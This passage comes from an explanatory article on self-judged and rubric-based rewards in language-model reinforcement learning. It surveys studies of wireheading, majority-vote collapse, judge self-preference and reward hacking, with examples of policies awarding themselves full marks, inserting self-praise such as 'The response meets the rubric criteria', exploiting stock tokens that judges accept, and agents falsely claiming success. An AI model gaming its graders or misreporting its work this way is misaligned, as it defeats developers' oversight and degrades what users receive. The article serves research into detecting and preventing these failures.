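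Office work is harder to check with a program, since there are many acceptable ways to write a report or lay out a spreadsheet. For *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected public files from the web and built 4,000 tasks around them, each with a rubric of about 15 items on average. Claude Opus 4.5 attempted every task, and the researchers compared its files with the rubric. When the files failed an item, the researchers revised the rubric if the item was unreasonable and otherwise had Claude correct its work.

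Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 3,000 of Claude's solutions and used the remaining 1,000 tasks for reinforcement learning. The judge, Qwen3.6-Plus, looked at images of the model's finished files next to Claude's versions and scored the model's files against the rubric. An attempt that produced no file got 0. A judge that could open the files and run tools might have caught more errors, but they considered it too slow for training and used one only for the final test.

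On GDPval, a test of professional tasks, the model's score rose from 32.4% to 45.3% with fine-tuning, then to 51.0% with reinforcement learning. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 48.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the results, so the gain from reinforcement learning was not limited to the preferences of the judge used in training. Reinforcement learning raised scores about as much on tasks with other outputs, such as audio and video (6.1 points), as on the office files the training had focused on (5.6 points), whereas fine-tuning had helped much more with office files.

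### Same model, copy or outside judge

The judges in the recipes above are related to the policy in quite different ways. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the policy and the judge shared the same parameters, so each update to the policy also changed the judge. If training strengthens a mistaken belief, the model will write answers based on it and grade them as correct.

A judge copied from the policy starts with the same parameters but can change separately. If the developer freezes the copy, its standards stay as they were at the start of training. If the developer trains it on other data, it can improve without picking up the policy's new habits. *Kimi K2* refers to an actor and a critic but doesn't specify whether they share parameters or are separate copies, so it is hard to predict how the critic's judgement would shift during a long run.

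Training the policy doesn't change an outside judge such as the one in *Agent-R²*, but the policy can still learn the judge's weaknesses. An outside judge also isn't necessarily independent of the policy. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* and *Agent-R²* both trained one Qwen model with rewards from another, and models from one company may have learned similar mistakes from similar data. For some visual puzzles, Moonshot checked K2.5's answers with the original K2, which was a fixed judge but also the model K2.5 was built from.

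The information given to the judge may matter as much as the choice of model. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the policy gets only a question, while the judge also gets the passage of a scientific document that contains the answer. Claude's files had a similar role in *Agent-R²*. In the lamp shop, even a critic with the same parameters as the policy could detect the missing refund if it had the shop's records.

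A smaller judge can train a better policy than a larger one. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges. One was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts. The other was a probe, a small classifier that read a score from the internal activity of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With everything else equal, the probe produced the better policy on a set of science questions. Probes on larger models did less well, possibly because they gave many answers almost the same high score, which provided little training signal.

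### Verifiable and self-judged rewards compared

A verifier takes work to write and test, but each check then needs little more than a sandbox. A critic can start with a few rubrics and some preference data, but the expense comes during training. Comparing every pair among *K* answers takes *K*(*K* − 1)/2 judgements, which is 6 for four answers and 120 for sixteen.

| | Verifiable reward | Self-judged reward |
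|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Tasks with an outcome that a program can check | Any task on which the model can compare answers, including matters of taste |
| Cost | Mostly in advance, for verifiers and environments | Mostly during training, for the critic's comparisons |
| Typical error | Ignores what the check leaves out, or rejects a correct result in an unexpected form | Prefers a style, such as confident answers, or misses mistakes that the policy also makes |
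| Effect of a stronger policy | More tasks become too easy to provide a signal, and a coding agent may find ways around the tests | The critic may improve with the policy, but the policy may also get better at pleasing it |

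## What happens when a model's own grades are its reward

A policy that supplies its own reward can raise that reward either by doing the task better or by grading itself more generously. How much control the policy has over the grade largely determines which of these training favours.

### Why full marks always win

In the extreme case, the policy writes an answer and then a grade between 0 and 1, and that grade is its entire reward. Africa and Ting (2026) prove in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that the best strategy is then to give every answer a grade of 1.

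Let *h* be the highest expected reward the policy can get while grading itself honestly. On a hard task, *h* is less than 1 because even the policy's best work sometimes falls short. Since the grade is the reward, the policy can gain an average of 1 − *h* by always giving itself a 1, whatever its answer. For example, if a lamp shop agent's best work would average 0.7 under honest grading, the agent gains 0.3 by always giving itself a 1, even if it never issues a refund.

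Honest work doesn't pay off later either. Suppose the task repeats, and each reward counts *γ* times as much as the one before it, where *γ* is less than 1. Full marks at every step earn 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*), which is the most that any strategy can earn. One honest step followed by the best possible strategy earns at most *h* + *γ*/(1 − *γ*). The difference is the same as before:

1/(1 − *γ*) − [*h* + *γ*/(1 − *γ*)] = 1 − *h*

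The proof identifies the strategy with the highest reward, but training still has to reach it. That is probably easy here, because grades vary from attempt to attempt and training makes highly graded attempts more likely, whether or not the answers deserved those grades.

### Testing the argument

Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
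|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside score |
| Honest | Yes | Outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them came from the grade's effect on the reward. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. The outside score for a summary measured how much its wording overlapped with a reference summary. Each run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

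When Llama's own grade was its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The average grade exceeded the outside score by about 0.92 for summaries but only 0.20 for film reviews. Part of the gap for summaries was ordinary overconfidence, since the models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when the grade had no effect on the reward. Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

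The experiment is small, and wording overlap is a crude measure that gives a good summary a low score if it uses different words. A more important limitation is that the training update covered the grade as well as the answer, so a high grade directly made the model more likely to write high grades. Most recipes for self-judged rewards don't work this way. For example, Yuan and colleagues trained their model to write the answers it had graded highly, but not to repeat the grades. A policy trained like this has to write something its critic will rate highly, rather than simply award itself a 1.

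### A critic that the policy has to persuade

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems using its own grades as the reward. The model wrote solutions, then read each one and answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". The update changed how likely the model was to write each solution but did not directly train its grading.

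At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, closely tracking that of a version rewarded using the true answers. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the critic worked about as well as using the model in training, so sharing parameters did not noticeably worsen the verdicts.

When the researchers trained for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic and had little connection to the problems. Some repeated the final answer over and over, and others contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The policy had learned to get a "Yes" for wrong solutions, much as a policy can learn to exploit a separate judge.

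Adding more judges did not prevent accuracy from collapsing again. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the model's verdicts with those of three frozen models from other developers. This made the reward smoother, but the policy found patterns that most of the judges accepted.

Putting the correct answer into the critic's prompt for a small, random share of the problems helped much more. Accuracy stayed stable when the critic had answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had answers to 1%. This is probably because the policy can't distinguish these problems from the rest. A stock phrase that gets high grades from the critic on other problems earns a low reward on these, which makes the phrase less likely everywhere.

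This result gives some support to Moonshot's practice of refreshing K2's critic with verifiable tasks. But in the experiment, the problems with known answers were the same kind as those without, whereas K2's critic also judges creative writing.

### Rewards from agreement or confidence

Some self-generated rewards don't need a critic. With majority voting, the policy answers a problem several times, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. With a confidence reward, an answer gets a higher reward when the policy was more confident in the words it wrote. Researchers have mostly tested both on mathematics, where they can compare the reward with the true answers, so these tests provide some of the clearest measurements of self-reward drift, the growing gap between a self-generated reward and real quality.

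Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems. At its peak, accuracy on new problems was about double the original model's. On two of the sets, this matched training with true answers. On the hardest set, accuracy peaked and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which maximizes this reward because identical answers always agree.

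He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show how agreement feeds on itself. Let *p* be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer. If an update fully reached the optimum described in the previous section, which balances reward against distance from the old policy, the new probability would be

*p*new = *p* · exp(1/*τ*) / [*p* · exp(1/*τ*) + 1 − *p*]

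With *τ* = 0.5, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 83% after one update and 97% after two. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. The formula does not depend on whether the majority answer is right. When the researchers trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, its answer changed between right and wrong in only 3 cases. In the other 22, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

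Training a model on its own majority votes can destroy its accuracy if most of the majority answers are wrong at the start. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way on competition problems that it could rarely solve. Its answers to each problem became almost unanimous, and its accuracy fell to zero. The share of wrong majorities rises sharply with problem difficulty, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

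Confidence rewards tend to do worse, and how they fail depends on the formula. If the reward is the probability of the whole answer, every extra token lowers it, so the policy learns to write very short answers. If the reward is the average certainty per token, the policy can raise it by repeating itself. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that a confidence reward led to collapse in every setting they tried. Majority voting brought lasting gains only for models already specialised in mathematics.

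### Why wrong votes can still help

These failures make the early success of majority voting hard to explain. If voting only makes a model's most common answers more common, its accuracy on new problems shouldn't double. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. A training step combines the updates from hundreds of problems, and each problem's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Wrong votes on different problems push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while correct votes push it in a shared direction and add up.

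To test this, the researchers compared two ways of corrupting the rewards. In one, they flipped correct and incorrect at random. In the other, they flipped the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows how well the resulting update lined up with the update from true answers. A value of 1 means the same direction, apart from sampling error, and a negative value means that training pushes the model the wrong way:

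| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors only made the update smaller, in line with the earlier formula for a faulty verifier, but systematic errors ruined it. Majority voting scored 1.00, so its mistakes behaved like random ones. A reward model trained on preferences scored 0.98. The shortfall is small but comes from preferences that apply to every problem, so a larger batch can't average it away.

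Training with voting and training with true answers moved the model in the same direction at each step but led to different results. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the model's majority answers on a standard mathematics test rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true answers. Errors from successive steps built up slightly faster than random errors would have. The runs were too short to reach a collapse, so they explain voting's early benefit better than its later failure.

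### Judges that prefer their own answers

A critic's errors are more dangerous if they follow a pattern. One suspected pattern is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for it in tasks where the right verdict can be determined by a program. The judges read code and decided which unit tests it would pass. Most judges were more likely to overlook a failure in their own code than in code from unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely, but this ratio compares two small error rates, since 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. On medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100.

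A judge can overlook its own mistakes without favouring itself. If it misunderstood a problem when it wrote the program, it will probably misunderstand it again when it grades the program. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated such errors from self-favouring by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often still preferred the wrong answer to the better one. On average, uncertainty about the right answer accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. A smaller bias remained in about half of the cases.

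Evidence on whether models favour their own choices in matters of taste is mixed. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose story ingredients from a fixed list, so that no model could recognise its own prose, and then grade their own and one another's choices. Kimi K2.6 gave its own choices an average of 4.88 out of 7 and those of other models 3.79, the largest gap of any model. But nearly every other judge also ranked K2.6's choices among the best. The researchers found no overall self-preference after adjusting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same score. The same choices still scored about 0.4 points higher when the prompt labelled them "your own selection" than when it attributed them to another language model.

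By contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in full medical answers even when the judges didn't know who had written them. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, and removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. The results may differ because full answers have a style and a list of story ingredients doesn't. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also treats style and the data used in later training as the two factors behind self-preference.

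Pombal and colleagues found the strongest self-preference in pairwise comparisons, which is the format K2's critic uses. But K2 wrote all the answers that its critic compares, so a general preference for its own work can't favour one over another, although a preference for a particular style can.

### What ranking removes and what it leaves

Ranking answers against each other stops the model from raising its reward by giving every answer full marks. If each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, as in the earlier illustration, one answer can gain only if another loses, however lenient the grading becomes.

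Suppose the critic scores answers to the question about the cracked lamp by adding a confidence bonus to their quality. Answer A says the lamp is safe to use, and it has a quality of 0.5 and is fully confident. Answer B warns about the wiring, and it has a quality of 0.8 but gets no confidence bonus.

| Critic | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bonus of 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | B |
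| The same, with 0.1 added to every score | 0.8 | 0.9 | B |
| Confidence bonus of 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | A |

Adding 0.1 to every score doesn't change how the answers rank. Subtracting the group's mean from ordinary scores would also remove this kind of inflation, as long as the scores don't reach the top of the scale. Once every answer gets full marks, the scores no longer differ and training stops, whereas a ranking still separates the answers.

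A larger confidence bonus reverses the result, and neither ranking nor subtracting the mean can correct this. The bonus also applies to every other prompt on which answers differ in confidence. In Wilson and colleagues' terms, these errors share a direction, so they add up across a batch, as the errors from the length rule did. If the critic shares parameters with the policy, training on confident answers might increase the bonus further, though none of these experiments tested this.

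This kind of drift is hard to notice when the reward is a win share, because the average stays at 0.5 whether the answers are getting better, worse or just more confident. If the reward were a score, a developer could at least see it rise and check whether quality had risen too. With win shares, the developer has to compare the critic's rankings with those of people or an independent judge, and repeat the comparison during training.

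### How long the gains last

Several of these experiments ran long enough to show when self-generated rewards stopped helping:

| Reward | Model and training problems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (Shafayat and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 17,398 mathematics problems | Peak after 400 to 600 steps, then collapse |
| Majority vote (Rahman and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B, science questions | Early gains, collapse after 500 steps |
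| Most stable settings found (He, Zuo and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, about 17,000 mathematics problems | Collapse after about 1,000 steps |
| Majority vote (He, Zuo and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 32 or 128 mathematics problems | Stable for all 600 steps |

The step counts are only roughly comparable, because the experiments processed different numbers of problems per step. In the last study, runs with 512 or more problems went wrong and runs with 128 or fewer did not. The researchers think a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. Even training on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority votes were wrong improved accuracy on other tests. This is a little surprising, since Wilson and colleagues expected errors to build up when a model is trained repeatedly on the same problems.

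The starting model also matters. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B gained from majority voting only after fine-tuning on worked reasoning. Fine-tuning on the final solutions to the same problems did not help. They also propose choosing a base model by how long it trains under majority voting before collapsing. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from training with true answers, and measuring the time to collapse used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training.

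Self-judgement worked for longer when checking an answer was much easier than finding it. In the same study, models had to combine given numbers into a sum that reaches a target, then judge whether their own solution was correct. Around step 200, the policy began to exploit its critic and the rewards became less accurate. The rewards then became more accurate again, and accuracy on new puzzles kept improving. For the instruction-tuned version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from just over 60% to over 80%. The base version learned with only one of the two critic prompts tested.

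Some evidence also comes from a task that is harder to verify. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model to answer questions about a text and added a self-judged reward for answers that the text supported. They tested it on texts that contradict common knowledge, where the model should follow the text. It scored 70.4%, compared with 61.8% for a model that had learned only from an exact-match verifier and 28.2% before training. But on new questions of the kinds used in training, the added reward lowered the average score from 62.1% to 57.0%, mostly because of a large drop on one of the eight datasets.

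A developer can keep the early gains by stopping training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to find when performance peaks. Creative writing has no such answers, so people would have to rate samples throughout training.

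## How models exploit judges that score by rubric

A separate judge keeps a policy from grading itself, but the policy can still learn which of the judge's mistakes earn a reward. A rubric should limit this, because the judge has to check specific criteria, such as whether an answer mentions a certain risk. In May 2026, researchers at the data company Scale AI published measurements of how well rubrics limit this problem.

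### Scale AI's experiment

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. For every criterion, the judge returned *g* = 1 if the answer met it and 0 otherwise. Each criterion had a weight *w*, which was negative if it described something undesirable. The reward was

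*R* = [ Σ *w* · *g* (positive criteria) + Σ |*w*| · (1 − *g*) (negative criteria) ] / Σ |*w*| (all criteria)

For the question about the cracked lamp, a rubric might give 3 points for advising the customer to unplug it, 5 for warning about the wiring, and −2 for advertising a new lamp. An answer with only the advice to unplug it earns (3 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.5. If the judge wrongly credits the answer with the wiring warning too, the reward is 1.

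The researchers trained one model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, in each subject. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades had no effect on training. Before training, the researchers compared several candidate judges with the panel's majority verdict. The table shows errors as a percentage of all verdicts:

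| Judge | Wrong credits, medicine | Wrong rejections, medicine | Wrong credits, science | Wrong rejections, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

All three erred mostly by being too lenient. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* used the last type of model as its judge, though the paper's concrete subgoals may be easier to check than these criteria.

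### How the share of wrong credits grew

A rising reward can mean better answers, more mistakes by the judge, or both. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. They call the share of these that the whole panel rejects the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

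Suppose the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria. If the panel unanimously rejects four and disagrees about two, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The first values mostly reflect the judge's ordinary mistakes, because the policy had hardly begun to adapt to it. The values may have risen later because the policy produced more answers that misled the judge, or because real improvements became rarer, so that the same number of mistakes made up a larger share of the new credits. Real improvement did stop with the weak judge in medicine, where the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 350 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The exploitation rate rose similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters,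 so the problem wasn't limited to the smallest model.

The researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The original model scored 21.4%. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge peaked at 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. The researchers trained only one model per judge and subject, so they can't tell how much these scores would vary if they repeated the training.

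### Three kinds of judging error

The researchers collected 53,447 wrong credits and had GPT-5.4 describe why each had happened. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here apply them to the cracked lamp:

| Error | Criterion | Answer that gets credit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | Advises unplugging the lamp and having it inspected | "Unplug the lamp." | 36.0% |
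| Treating something implied as stated | Explains that a crack can expose live wiring | "A cracked lamp can be dangerous." | 34.6% |
| Accepting something related | Warns of electric shock | "A damaged lamp can start a fire." | 29.4% |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The first kind persisted despite an instruction in the prompt to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. A rubric with one requirement per criterion would presumably prevent some of these errors.

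However, the classification assumes that the panel was right. GPT-5.4, itself a panel member, was asked why the training judge "was fooled", which did not allow for the possibility that the panel had been too strict.

### A warning signal without a judge

Grading every checkpoint with three of the most capable models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore derived a warning signal from the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then compute how probable those answers are with and without the rubric, averaged per token:

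gap = mean of [ log *p*(answer | question) − log *p*(answer | question, rubric) ]

If the average log-probability is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like the ones it writes when it can see the rubric.

Those answers are a good target. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model a score of 0.75 when it had the rubric, but never gave the policy trained with the weak judge more than 0.38 without the rubric. In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of training or nearly so, so it didn't indicate when to stop.

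The signal can't reveal a flaw in the rubric, because it measures how closely the policy follows that rubric. It improved throughout the runs with the strong judge, although those runs made the answers worse by another measure.

### When the rubric rewards the wrong thing

That measure came from the panel's three models, which compared the original medical model with the one trained by the strong judge. When they used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When they judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7:

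| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the share of requested safety disclaimers that answers included rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Longer answers also contained more false claims. But the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many requested items an answer included, so the policy seems to have made more errors mainly by saying more.

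A stronger judge reduced the drop in overall rating but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The size of the reversal depends partly on how the researchers instructed the judges. They gave the judges no rubric for the individual question, but asked them to rate conciseness, among other qualities, and to score a long list with several errors lower than a short, accurate answer. These instructions favour the original model's style. On HealthBench questions, where the answers grew less, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. No people compared the two models' answers, and some patients might prefer the more complete ones.

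A rubric can also require something false. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models write rubrics for questions that the supplied documents could not answer. One question asked for a single figure for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full credit for "0.0%" because no prevention trials existed, though a lack of trials doesn't show that a drug never works. An answer that claimed 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest one scored 36. An attacking model that could read the rubric wrote dishonest answers that scored at least as high as the honest answer on 8% to 26% of 150 such questions, depending on which model had written the rubric. A policy trained with reinforcement learning has to find such flaws by trial and error, so these rates don't predict how often it would exploit them.

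### Whether the panel is a fair standard

The exploitation rate is only as reliable as the panel. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, but models that learned from similar data can share mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared all the judges with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies passes and failures, with 100 as a perfect score:

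| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |

GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, agreed with the experts as well as the panel did, so there is no particular reason to trust the panel over it when the two disagree. The panel marked 15% to 28% of the strong judge's new credits as wrong, but some of those may have been right. The evidence against the weak judge is firmer, because it agreed less with the experts and the HealthBench score of the model trained with it fell. However, the experts used different rubrics and graded answers from older GPT-4 models, so nobody has checked the panel against people on the long answers that appear late in training.

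*ImpossibleRubrics* shows how much such figures can depend on the final arbiter. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the attacks on them and all the scores fixed, and changed only the model setup that decided whether an attack was dishonest. The share of successful attacks was 33%, 76% or 67%, depending on the setup. The other two setups counted every attack that the strictest one did, so they differed over borderline cases.

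The choice of arbiter has less effect on a trend over time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a second Scale AI project, trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same test answers every 20 steps. GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. In science, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. If Claude were just stricter by a fixed amount, its scores would be lower but would rise and fall with GPT-4o-mini's. The researchers acknowledge that a judge whose errors change with the policy's style could still produce this pattern, for example by becoming stricter as answers grow more formulaic.

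### Self-praise and other empty phrases

Some exploits describe a good answer instead of giving one. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, fine-tuned a model on answers written with access to the rubric, then trained it with reinforcement learning on science questions. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, the model described the required derivation, stated that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave it full marks, while a competing model that wrote out equations got 0.648.

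After 600 steps, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers. When the same judge regraded these answers with an instruction not to credit mere claims of compliance, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Another policy, which had started from a different kind of imitation training, used such phrases in only 1.7% of its answers, and its score barely fell. Moonshot's rule that K2 must not explain why its answer is good addresses the same weakness.

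In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's preferences a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known preference to the reward, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight runs. On instruction-following tasks, it discovered the favoured words after about 116 steps, a favoured format after 301 and self-praise after 478. It found shortcuts sooner when they already tended to occur in good answers. The self-praise bonus also did lasting harm. A model trained on medical questions without any bonus improved from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench, while one trained with the self-praise bonus fell to 36.1.

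Whether a policy finds a flaw also depends on how often it produces the relevant phrase by chance. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) showed that symbols and stock openings can make a judge accept wrong answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested which of these flaws a policy exploits first, using judges that compared mathematics answers with a reference solution and had no rubric. If a policy opens 2% of its 256 answers per step with nothing but "Thought process:", and the judge accepts 60% of these, the phrase is rewarded about three times per step. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the flaw with the most rewards per step by this calculation. The judge's error rate alone predicted the first exploit in only six of those runs.

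A judge's average accuracy was a poor guide to how well it resisted exploitation. One judge was more accurate than another on ordinary answers (97.9% compared with 93.3%) but accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, while the other accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in one. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a trick may be the only rewarded attempt in its group. An accepted trick there received about 2.6 times the advantage it got on easy problems. However, Lyu and colleagues had to plant the trick phrases in the policy's fine-tuning data, and without them no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

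### Judges of tool use

These experiments all used single written answers, and none trained an agent that uses tools. Researchers have measured how often judges err on tool use, but have rarely measured how a policy adapts to those errors. Exploitation was less of a risk for K2's judged tool dialogues, because Moonshot used them as examples to imitate and did not train the agent that wrote them to satisfy the judge.

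False claims of success, like the lamp shop's false refund, are common. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 τ²-bench trajectories from eight families of models. In 616 of the 1,730 failed attempts, the agent's last message claimed success. Advani then tested whether five judges could tell these false successes from real ones. Even the best combination of judge and prompt ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one only 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task description did not help. They tended to treat confident wording as evidence of success, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when Advani removed the agent's final message. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

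Telling a judge to check every step worked much better in a simpler setting. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a refund desk with a scripted agent and inserted one fault at a time, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 33% of faultless runs. When a fault left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged the faulty and faultless versions of the run equally often. With the full trajectory and an instruction to check each step, the same model caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of 100 faultless runs. It still missed most promises that the agent had invented in its reply.

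Advani also had judges go through the conversation turn by turn, with little success. The scripted agent always followed the same six steps, so a missing step was easy to notice, but real agents take many different routes. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), judges misclassified 9% to 24% of trajectories on phone tasks. *BabelJudge* (2026) pads trajectories with useless steps to test whether judges prefer the longer version.

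A few projects describe agents that exploit such errors during training. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) rewarded coding agents partly on a judge's verdict about each stage of their work. If a criterion asks for repeated rounds of fixing and testing, an agent can run the same test several times without changing anything, and the judge may accept that. The researchers added a program that penalises repeated and empty commands, but did not report how often agents did this. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes "tool-call hacking" by research agents trained with reinforcement learning. These agents choose their own searches, so they also influence which sources count when their reward is computed.

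## Ways to keep a judged reward tied to real quality

Developers often need a judge despite its mistakes, because no program can score tone or helpfulness. They can limit the effect of those mistakes by changing how the judge's score enters the reward, which criteria the rubric includes, how far and in which direction the policy may move, or when training stops.

### Counting the judge only when the answer is right

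A policy can't gain from a persuasive wrong answer if the judge's score counts only when the answer is correct. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on questions about agriculture, law and medicine. Its method, K2V (unrelated to Kimi K2), first creates questions whose answers a program can check. A language model extracts facts from ordinary texts and links them into a network. K2V takes two linked facts, hides one of the three things they connect, and has a model turn the rest into a fill-in-the-blank question. The hidden name is the correct answer.

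A model also writes a checklist of what sound reasoning on that question should contain, and a judge marks each item as passed or failed. The reward is

*R* = *F* + *C* · (6 + *p*)

Without the gate, the reward would be *F* + 6*C* + *p*, where *F* is a score of up to 0.75 for following the required format, *C* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the share of checklist items passed.

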